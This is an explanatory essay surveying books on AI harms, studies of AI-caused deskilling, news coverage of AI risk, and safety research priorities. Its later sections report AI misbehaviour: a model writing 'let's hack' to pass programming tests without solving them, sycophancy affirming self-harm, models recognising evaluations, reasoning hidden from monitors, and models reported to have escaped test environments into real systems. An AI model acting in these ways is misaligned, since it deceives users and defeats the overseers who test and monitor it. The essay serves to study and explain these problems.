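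The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Obsolete* (2026), accepts that AI works and tries to bring present harms and extinction into one argument. He writes that a tiny group of people is trying to make everyone else obsolete by building a machine that produces labour itself. Owners have always been able to replace some workers with machines, but they still needed people for the remaining work, and those people could bargain. A machine that can do all the work would take away that bargaining power.

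Lovely argues that competition connects this to loss of control. Companies racing to replace labour will make their systems only as safe as is profitable, so the same race produces both the job losses and the dangerous AI. He adds that an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would still leave most people powerless. He wants a mass movement to stop the project, modelled on the 1980s campaign for a nuclear freeze. Yudkowsky and Soares also want a halt, but their main reason for it, unlike Lovely's, would disappear if someone learned to build a safe superintelligence.

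According to the publisher's description, carried by Agenda Bookshop, Lovely's book takes existing concerns seriously but "implores us to keep our eye on the ball", meaning the attempt to replace people. So the book addresses present harms but gives them less emphasis. A writer for the Hoover Institution objects that the title encourages people to think of humans against machines, when humans still decide how to use AI. This seems unfair, because the opponents in the book are very rich people.

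| Author | Leading harm | Cause | When | Certainty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carr | Deskilling | Automation that leaves people nothing to practise | Already happening | Moderate | Design that keeps people in practice |
| Doctorow | Worse work | Bosses and an investment bubble | Already happening | High | Pop the bubble, fight bosses |
| Vallor | Identity harm | Mistaking a reflection of the past for a mind | Already happening | Moderate | Decide afresh what AI is for |
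| Harari | Loss of human control over culture and politics | AI that decides and invents for itself | Starting | Moderate | Institutions that correct themselves |
| Hao | Concentrated power | Companies that take data, labour and land | Already happening | High | Smaller systems, built with communities |
| Bender and Hanna | Present harms | Hype | Already happening | High | Question, refuse, ridicule |
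| Lovely | Human obsolescence | A race to replace labour | Started, with the worst to come | Moderate | Stop, through a mass movement |

Another coder could rate several of these cells differently, especially those for certainty. Lovely is sure of what the companies want but much less sure that they'll succeed, so "moderate" is an average of the two. The timing column is clearer. Most of these authors say the harm has already begun, so their claims can be tested now, unlike a forecast of extinction. Researchers have tested Carr's claims the most.

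### Does AI make people less skilled?

The best-known field evidence comes from four Polish clinics. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. From then on, the appointment date determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

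Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. If AI caused the drop, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed adenomas they would once have found. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

However, the study compared two periods, and AI may not have been the only thing that changed between them. Patients in the later group were slightly younger and more of them were men, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. It also points out that two other measures should have fallen if the doctors had really lost skill, but neither fell significantly.

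That last objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about a fifth, the same proportion as the headline result, but the number varies so much from patient to patient that chance could explain the fall. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, held steady at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that a fall of nearly half is still consistent with the data.

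A newer study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

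| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had the AI. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse between the first phase and the last, and three got better.

Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian team suggests a way to reconcile them. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work. The Norwegians had stopped using it, so a loss of skill could have appeared and then worn off. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on AI, because it didn't measurably help them. With 13 doctors in one study and 19 in the other, neither explanation is well supported.

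Even if the Polish drop is real, patients as a group might still gain. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic's doctors gain 8.1 points when the AI is on and lose 6 when it is off. If the clinic uses AI in a share *a* of its examinations, it breaks even when

8.1 × *a* = 6 × (1 − *a*), so *a* ≈ 0.43

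and it finds adenomas in more patients overall if it uses AI more often than that. The sum is generous to AI. If doctors in the trials had already lost some skill, their unaided results would make the AI look better than it was.

Doctors can also keep a skill but fail to use it, which was Carr's other worry. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes experiments in which accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Even physicians trained in AI literacy followed bad advice. Sánchez calls the Polish result only a "signal", the review's label for findings that rest on one study or on a design open to other explanations.

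### People who are still learning

AI could cause experienced workers to lose a skill or keep students from ever acquiring it. The effect on students is easier to test, because researchers can randomly decide who gets AI and then give everyone the same exam without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some could use GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for people who had never had it. The AI group also skipped nearly twice as many.

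Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the 12 practice problems, but almost anyone could pass with GPT-5's help. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with scores of 71 and 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

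How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared. People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the results show that those who had AI got less practice, or tried less hard once it was gone. The experiments did not test whether months of use lead to deskilling.

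Results from longer studies are mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which unrestricted AI helped pupils with maths practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A version that guided them through the problems avoided most of this harm. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot improved learning. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, either with or without the chatbot. Those who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, and the gain was still there a week later. The results may differ because chatbots help students learn when they explain a new topic but hinder learning when they solve the exercises.

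Trials in university courses have also had mixed results. Jing Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which students did worse with an AI tutor (*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*).

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found a gain in learning instead. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as tutors that ask questions before giving answers, or simulated clients for students to interview. The trial randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or wait a term. On supervised exams without AI, the tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The true effect could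 plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations.

Li and colleagues think their tools worked because instructors built them for their own students, whereas in other studies one tool was imposed from above. Doctorow would probably like this explanation, since the instructors were what he calls centaurs, people assisted by machines. But the trial didn't test it, because the comparison classes were waiting for their own instructors' tools and none received a centrally designed one. The researchers also excluded results from ten courses because students could have used AI in the exams. That was sensible, but they hadn't planned it in advance.

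Among programmers, the evidence is closer to Carr's prediction. A randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, found that access to AI reduced programmers' mastery of an unfamiliar code library. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed more signs of AI tended to improve more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite competitions, who may have used AI to practise harder rather than less. This study was observational, so the slower users might have improved slowly even without AI.

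### Why surveys can't settle it

People can overestimate how much AI has taught them. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a board game with an AI's help and then without it. In the unaided games, they did not reliably outperform people who had never had help, but they rated their own success higher. Scores earned with AI can also mislead people who assess others' skills. In the logic puzzles Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) used for *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who had asked AI for help did worse alone than their scores with AI suggested.

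This weakens one of the most widely quoted findings on the subject. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon asked 319 office and professional workers for examples of how they used AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically, while those more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey measured how much effort people believed they made, not what they could do without AI or whether their abilities had declined.

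Usage records can't fill the gap either. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled studies can measure learning but only in small settings, while companies' records cover millions of people but don't show whether any of them learned anything. To settle Carr's claim for experienced professionals, a study would have to follow them for years and test them regularly without AI, alongside similar people who had never used it, a group that is getting harder to find.

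So far, Carr's mechanism has good support in cases where learners let AI do the exercise for them. There is much less evidence that it is already eroding whole professions, and that evidence comes mainly from the Polish study and the older experience of pilots.

### Can anyone test the claims about identity?

Parts of these claims can be tested. Auditors can check whether the hospital algorithm Vallor describes repeated past neglect by comparing how ill Black and white patients were when it gave them the same score. But this tests for bias, and the result would be the same whether or not AI had changed how people see themselves.

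*The AI Effect* (2023), by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, tested whether people define themselves by comparison with machines. In its experiments, participants who read about advances in AI rated the traits that distinguish people from machines as more essential to being human than other participants did. Vallor fears the opposite response, that people will come to see humanity as more like a machine. But her argument is about the effects of living and working with AI for years, whereas these participants spent only minutes reading about it.

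A company could run a longer test by giving AI to half its engineering teams now and to the rest in six months, much as Li and colleagues did with classes. Researchers could ask the engineers how competent they felt and count how often colleagues came to them for advice. This would show whether the engineer in Jacobin is typical. Harari's claim is harder to test because it is about an entire culture, and there is no version of that culture without AI to compare it with. Researchers could compare countries that adopt AI at different speeds, but those countries will differ in many other ways.

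Even a perfect study wouldn't fully settle the question, just as better figures wouldn't settle Kuyda and Huberman's disagreement about AI companions. Suppose the engineers who had AI stopped seeing themselves as experts, and most of them were happier. Vallor might say they had lost something they ought to value, while someone else might say they had got over their pride.

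## Which AI risks do news and film put first?

Researchers who coded thousands of news articles about AI found that, from mid-2021 to late 2024, those that mentioned harm mostly dealt with jobs, deception, privacy and bias. The common belief that journalists who write about AI are preoccupied with human extinction was therefore wrong for that period. It is harder to dismiss for September 2026, when a resignation at Anthropic put extinction at the top of the American evening news, but no one appears to have coded the coverage since then.

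### Sixteen thousand articles from 27 countries

The largest count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. It covers January 2022 to October 2024, which includes the launch of ChatGPT and the warnings that followed. The researchers gathered 42,853 English-language articles from national news outlets. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that described a negative effect of AI, 16,312 in all, and to summarise each effect in a sentence. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, using an existing list of AI risks and adding a category when a summary didn't fit. GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

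| Category | What it includes | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, financial instability, fake news, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Emotional harm, over-reliance, loss of human creativity and contact | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes, harassment, encouragement of violence | 8.3% |
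| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, AI that works against human interests | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use, mining | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can describe several harms. Economic harms alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles. Cognitive risks rank well ahead of content safety in the paper's results, although its abstract lists content safety before them.

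"Cognitive" is an odd label for a mixed group of risks. It includes AI-generated pictures giving people unrealistic ideas of how a body should look, people trusting a machine over their own judgement, and the feared loss of what the researchers call "humanness", meaning creativity and human touch. Carr's worry about skill and Vallor's about identity would both fit here. Articles raised cognitive risks about twice as often as existential ones.

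The existential category is also broad, covering loss of control as well as extinction, but it accounts for only about 1,180 of the 42,853 articles, or less than 3 percent. The researchers had already removed every article that contained nothing negative about AI.

The two human coders agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o often disagreed with them, so the researchers reported only the six of their twelve categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of what the humans had found. Even if GPT-4o missed three in ten existential warnings and never added one by mistake, the true share would be only about 10 percent, too low to support the belief about extinction. The mistakes matter more for the category covering structure and power, which the researchers had to drop. As a result, the study can't show whether journalists wrote a great deal about concentrated power, the harm that Hao puts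 first.

### Differences between countries and between left and right

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked more closely at six countries. They had also carried out the 27-country study, and drew both samples from the same database and months. The samples probably share many articles, so the six-country study doesn't independently confirm the 27-country one.

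This time they classified 12,385 articles that described a harm, using seven categories from an MIT repository that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o matched the human coders much more closely, perhaps because there were fewer categories. The table covers four of the seven categories and gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each one.

| | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
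|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

South African and American journalists wrote most about inequality, jobs and the environment. Journalists in the other four countries wrote most about malicious use, including cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. Allaham and colleagues suggest that social justice is particularly important in South Africa, but say they lack the local expertise to explain such differences. Over-reliance and the loss of human agency got the least coverage, in 9.3 percent of articles overall.

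In this study, extinction shares a category with every way an AI system can fail, including chatbots whose safeguards are easy to get around. That category appeared in 20.0 percent of American articles, but many of those were about software that doesn't work, so the figure overstates how often the articles discussed extinction.

The researchers also compared news with the papers that the MIT repository draws on. Misinformation ranked last of the seven risks in the papers but higher in the news. Ranks are more useful than percentages here because many of the papers try to list every risk, so 46 percent mention misinformation, whereas a news article usually has room for one or two harms.

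Allaham and colleagues rated the political leaning of the outlets behind the 7,893 American articles using Media Bias Fact Check, an independent website. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9 percent from left-leaning ones. These figures cover different kinds of complaint. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT was unfair to conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour, and that police had arrested Porcha Woodruff, then eight months pregnant, after facial recognition wrongly matched her to a carjacking.

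The same thing happened with malicious use, which appeared in 43.1 percent of right-leaning articles and 36.2 percent of left-leaning ones. Right-leaning articles often blamed a government using AI to push a leftist agenda, while left-leaning ones often blamed extremists spreading conspiracy theories. These articles get the same code even though, in Entman's terms, they identify different problems and blame different people. Category counts show what journalists write about, but two outlets with identical counts can leave their readers with opposite ideas of what needs fixing.

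Across the 27 countries studied, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning outlets. In the American sample, right-leaning outlets warned that AI might wipe out humanity, while left-leaning outlets criticized weak safeguards.

In Oceania, 23.1 percent of right-leaning articles dealt with existential risk, the highest share for any group in the 27-country study. This figure needs more caution because right-leaning outlets hardly feature in the region's sample. The sample may include only 13 of their articles, since three on existential risk and eight on societal risk would give the reported shares of 23.1 and 61.5 percent.

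### American newspapers before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) used human coders instead of a language model. Three graduate students read 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal and coded each on 40 variables, mostly with high agreement. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, so the study is useful as a baseline but provides no evidence about coverage since ChatGPT's release.

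Baseline coverage of AI is calm. Of the 208 articles, 90 percent focused on the present, and most used neither the language of hype nor that of disappointment. Benefits dominated in 46 percent and drawbacks in 37 percent. The most common complaint, in 53 percent of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. About a quarter mentioned bias or inequality, and a similar share raised concerns about power and regulation. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned massive job losses.

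Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whom the journalists quoted. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product described, compared with 12 percent of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. Former tech employees appeared in 32 articles, and costs dominated in 56 percent of those. Activists appeared in eight. The quotations may not have caused the tone, since a reporter who has already decided to write a critical article will look for critical sources. But if journalists take their tone even partly from their sources, coverage could change quickly once people inside the companies start to sound alarmed.

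### Evidence that the press is preoccupied with extinction

The two studies of 2022 to 2024 merge 34 months into one figure, which could hide a short burst of alarm. Suppose that the 16,312 articles in the larger study appeared at a steady rate, about 480 a month, and that half of the 1,180 existential ones appeared in just three months. Existential risk would then feature in

590 / (3 × 480) ≈ 41 percent

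of the articles in those months, and someone reading the news at the time could reasonably call the press preoccupied.

Those numbers are invented, but people do remember 2023 that way. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a March podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes a time when existential risk seemed to be "all anyone in AI wanted to talk about". More than 30,000 people had signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development. According to the podcast, people then started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world.

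The best evidence from that year is Roe and Perkins's analysis of how British headlines discussed ChatGPT and AI. Vicsek and colleagues cite it as a sign that the press emphasised concerns and risks more after ChatGPT than before. Headlines matter because many people read nothing else. But an alarming headline may be about cheating in exams or losing a job, so more alarm doesn't necessarily mean more coverage of extinction. Europe and the Middle East tied for the highest share of articles mentioning existential risk in the 27-country study, at only 9.0 percent.

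Other reviews suggest the press is less alarmed. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* quotes a description of coverage as "warning of imminent and systemic dangers" while also promising to solve society's problems. But it also cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found that coverage was positive and treated AI mainly as an economic story. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found more criticism of AI than earlier scholars had assumed, but much criticism of AI is about issues other than extinction.

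A stronger objection is that these counts treat all articles as equal. A front-page extinction warning counts the same as a paragraph about privacy at the end of a phone review. McCombs and Shaw coded major stories separately in 1968, but none of the AI studies seems to have done anything similar. Both studies of 2022 to 2024 also missed most articles behind paywalls. The belief might therefore be true of the most prominent stories in some months of 2023, but it isn't true of AI coverage as a whole in the years researchers have coded.

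### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. PBS News Hour covered the story the next evening and reported more than 70 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published the same day, put the number above 110 million.

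Other researchers had said much the same thing to far fewer people, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million views.

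Lichtenberg offers several reasons for the difference. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell". The public had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so a warning about AI companies reached people already annoyed with them. PBS reported another possible reason. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission.

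The post's early popularity may also have helped it spread further. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. Because this can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, a hundred million views don't make Coxon's warning any more credible than Sharma's. With only one such episode, nobody can separate the effect of a cascade from the effects of Hubinger's support or the summer's incidents.

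The largest count of articles comes from the news aggregator Ground News, whose page *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Says AI Labs 'Gambling With Our Lives'* lists 819 articles about the resignation. That is a lot for one resignation, but aggregators can count the same agency report many times. The tally also doesn't show how many articles that week covered other AI topics.

Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, describes fear of an AI apocalypse as the television networks' "consensus top story" in mid-September. He wrote for NewsBusters, a conservative site that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias. He is therefore a poor judge of whether ABC was hysterical, but he is more reliable on which story came first, since anyone can check the recording.

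Commentators with little else in common also thought extinction warnings got too much coverage. Graham (2026), in *BROADCAST BIAS*, an opinion piece for Fox News, compared the networks' warnings to panic about global warming and reported that President Trump had called extinction fears a "hoax". Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, blamed the technology industry for talking reporters into such coverage. He accused the press of spending weeks telling people that software had become as aware as a human and was about to kill everyone. Coxon hadn't said that; he explained in television interviews that current models can't cause extinction and that he feared later ones.

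Some journalists complained that Coxon's warning lacked specifics. Fortune (2026) pointed out that he proposed no legislation and named no leader who ought to resign. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct. Coxon described a problem and said who was to blame but proposed no remedy, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares posted a draft treaty online. Linehan (2026), in the Irish Times media column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that coverage of the whole debate left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

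Axios explained that in an AI lab, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Most people hear it as they would hear an engineer say that a plane had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

This evidence suggests that extinction was far more prominent in September 2026 than one would expect from the 7.2 percent average for 2022 to 2024. Nobody has shown that it overtook jobs or fraud across the press as a whole, or that it stayed prominent into the winter. A researcher could check both by applying the same categories to coverage from August to December 2026 and recording, week by week, which risks came first on the page or in the broadcast. To show whether the rise began before Coxon's post, the data would also need to include November 2024 to August 2026, which none of these studies covers.

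### Documentaries and fiction

There is much less coded evidence on film than on news. A documentary has to hold an audience for an hour or more, which favours a large question and a personal story. In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. He talks to people who expect catastrophe, people who expect abundance, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Judging by this premise, the film puts existential risk first, but sets it against the hope that AI will make life much better. Most of the news articles that researchers have coded dealt with smaller questions, such as whether a particular system is biased.

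The robot uprising is the most familiar AI plot in fiction, but it is only one of the four fears Cave and Dihal identify. The related British survey doesn't show how often films depict each fear, because respondents could also have read about it in a newspaper or heard about it from a friend.

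## What do technical safety researchers work on, and what do they fear?

Most technical safety research deals with faults in AI systems that people already use or soon will, such as cheating on tests or helping users commit crimes. Some of these researchers also think AI could kill everyone. The same monitoring program might catch a fraudster's AI agent this year and a runaway AI later, so what researchers work on doesn't show what they fear. Joint agendas, counts of papers and a survey of specialists provide evidence about the work, but the evidence about fears comes mostly from surveys of AI researchers in general, few of whom specialise in safety.

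### The main lines of work

Developers train a model partly by rewarding it for answers that people or automatic tests score highly. Alignment researchers study what happens when high-scoring answers aren't what anyone wanted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a system that wrote "let's hack" when developers scored its programming work, and found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. A chatbot that earns rewards for pleasing users can also learn to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI's checks missed that GPT-4o had become so agreeable that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Researchers try to prevent such behaviour with better feedback and by filtering harmful text out of the training data. Some are still developing Russell's idea of a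 machine that stays unsure what people want.

Interpretability researchers try to find the patterns inside a model that correspond to a concept such as deception, then change those patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changes too. If this worked well, it would answer Soares's complaint that engineers don't know what a model's billions of numbers do. Some developers already use interpretability to supplement their safety tests, but the Singapore contributors say it is unclear whether it works better than simpler methods.

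Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. In an uplift study, they give an AI to one group of people but not to another, and compare how well the two groups do at a task. These tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out.

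Models have also started to recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo's evaluation couldn't provide reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Bostrom warned in 2014 that an AI might behave well only while it was weak. A model that recognises a test needn't be planning to misbehave later, but its good behaviour in the test is still weak evidence that it is aligned.

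Robustness means a system keeps behaving as intended when given unfamiliar or hostile inputs. A road-sign detector should still recognize a sign with snow on it, and a chatbot shouldn't explain how to commit a crime when someone phrases the request cleverly. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Developers have made such attacks much harder but haven't stopped them. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can retrain them to remove the safeguards.

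Monitoring covers what happens after release. A filter might check a chatbot's answers before users see them, or a second AI might watch an agent's actions and block the risky ones. A monitor can also read the reasoning that many models write out, but that reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. In some experiments, models took an answer from a hint they shouldn't have used, then gave a logical argument for it. If developers train a model to produce reasoning that passes the monitor, the model may learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it.

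### What a technical finding looks like

The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives an example from research on open-weight models. Researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data, then tested how easily further training could teach the model what it had missed. The model was more than ten times as resistant to this retraining as models that researchers had tried to make safe after the main training. The best methods for making a finished model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining.

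The five questions used to compare popular books apply here too. The harm is a biological attack, and the cause is someone who retrains a freely available model to help with one. The Singapore contributors think a major AI-enabled attack may be possible within months or years. The remedy is for developers to filter their training data. The researchers can measure how well filtering works against biological knowledge, but it is unclear which other dangerous abilities it would work for.

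### What researchers agree should come first

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It drew on earlier lists from companies, governments and academics, and sorted research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. In the 2026 version, the contributors added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. Resilience includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing vulnerable software faster.

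The new version also groups its priorities into seven policy areas:

| Policy area | An example of the research it calls for |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of how well AI can attack computer systems |
| Biological and chemical security | Studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker |
| Child safety and image abuse | Shared filters that remove abuse material from training data |
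| Mental health and consumer protection | Trials of a model's effects on users, with gradual release |
| AI agents in the economy | Defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
| Open-weight models | Tests of what a model can do after someone retrains it for harm |
| Loss of control | Tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested |

Only the last area is mainly about the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes, though several of the others could contribute to it. The contributors write that AI systems can't yet escape human control for good, but that evidence of the necessary abilities is growing. They mention credible fears that some systems could soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". They also describe ways people could lose control without AI rebelling, such as by deliberately releasing highly independent agents, or through institutions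 gradually handing more decisions to AI.

Research priorities can understate how much researchers care about present harms. On child safety, the contributors consider the science fairly mature, and say the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. The need is urgent, and they cite an estimate that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000 percent between 2024 and 2025. But researchers may reasonably rank an urgent problem that more research would do little to solve below a less urgent one that nobody knows how to solve.

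The agenda is also bound to leave out some disagreements, because the contributors looked for broad consensus and excluded policy research. It was therefore very unlikely to include a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Russell and Tegmark, who have both written popular warnings, sat on the steering committee, and the contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Huawei. Members of such a group can agree on how to test a model even if they disagree about whether anyone should build it.

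The agenda complements the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and backed by 29 governments. The report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may waste effort on a risk that turns out to be small, but those that wait for clear evidence may act too late.

### What researchers publish

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, counted what researchers had actually produced. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results down to 383. They then read the papers and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed. From most to least common, the risks were:

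1. Noise and outliers, such as blurred images or wrongly labelled data
2. Lack of monitoring, including models whose workings nobody can follow
3. Misspecification, where developers misunderstand what a system needs to do
4. Lack of control enforcement, including goals that don't match human preferences
5. Unsafe exploration, where a system does damage while learning by trial and error
6. Adversarial attacks
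7. Changing conditions that differ from those in training
8. Undesirable behaviour, including systems that resist correction

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety extends ordinary safety engineering, such as aviation safety, and that people shouldn't equate it with preventing extinction.

Their conclusion is sound for the papers they counted, but those papers don't represent the whole field. The database search required the words "safe", "robust" or "align", or variations on them. In machine learning, "robust" often describes a method that copes with messy data, which probably helps explain why noise came first. The search left out online forums and most papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, where much research on loss of control first appears. It also ended on November 1, 2023, less than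 a year after ChatGPT's release, so it missed nearly all the work on today's AI agents.

### What specialists would fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Expert Survey* where more money would do the most good. Three of the eight team members work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The team invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had published on the topics in the survey. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated some of 105 research areas from 1 to 5.

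An area counted as important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. It counted as tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25. The numbers in brackets show how many people gave each rating.

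| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what new abilities larger models will have | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
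| Tests of cyberattack ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

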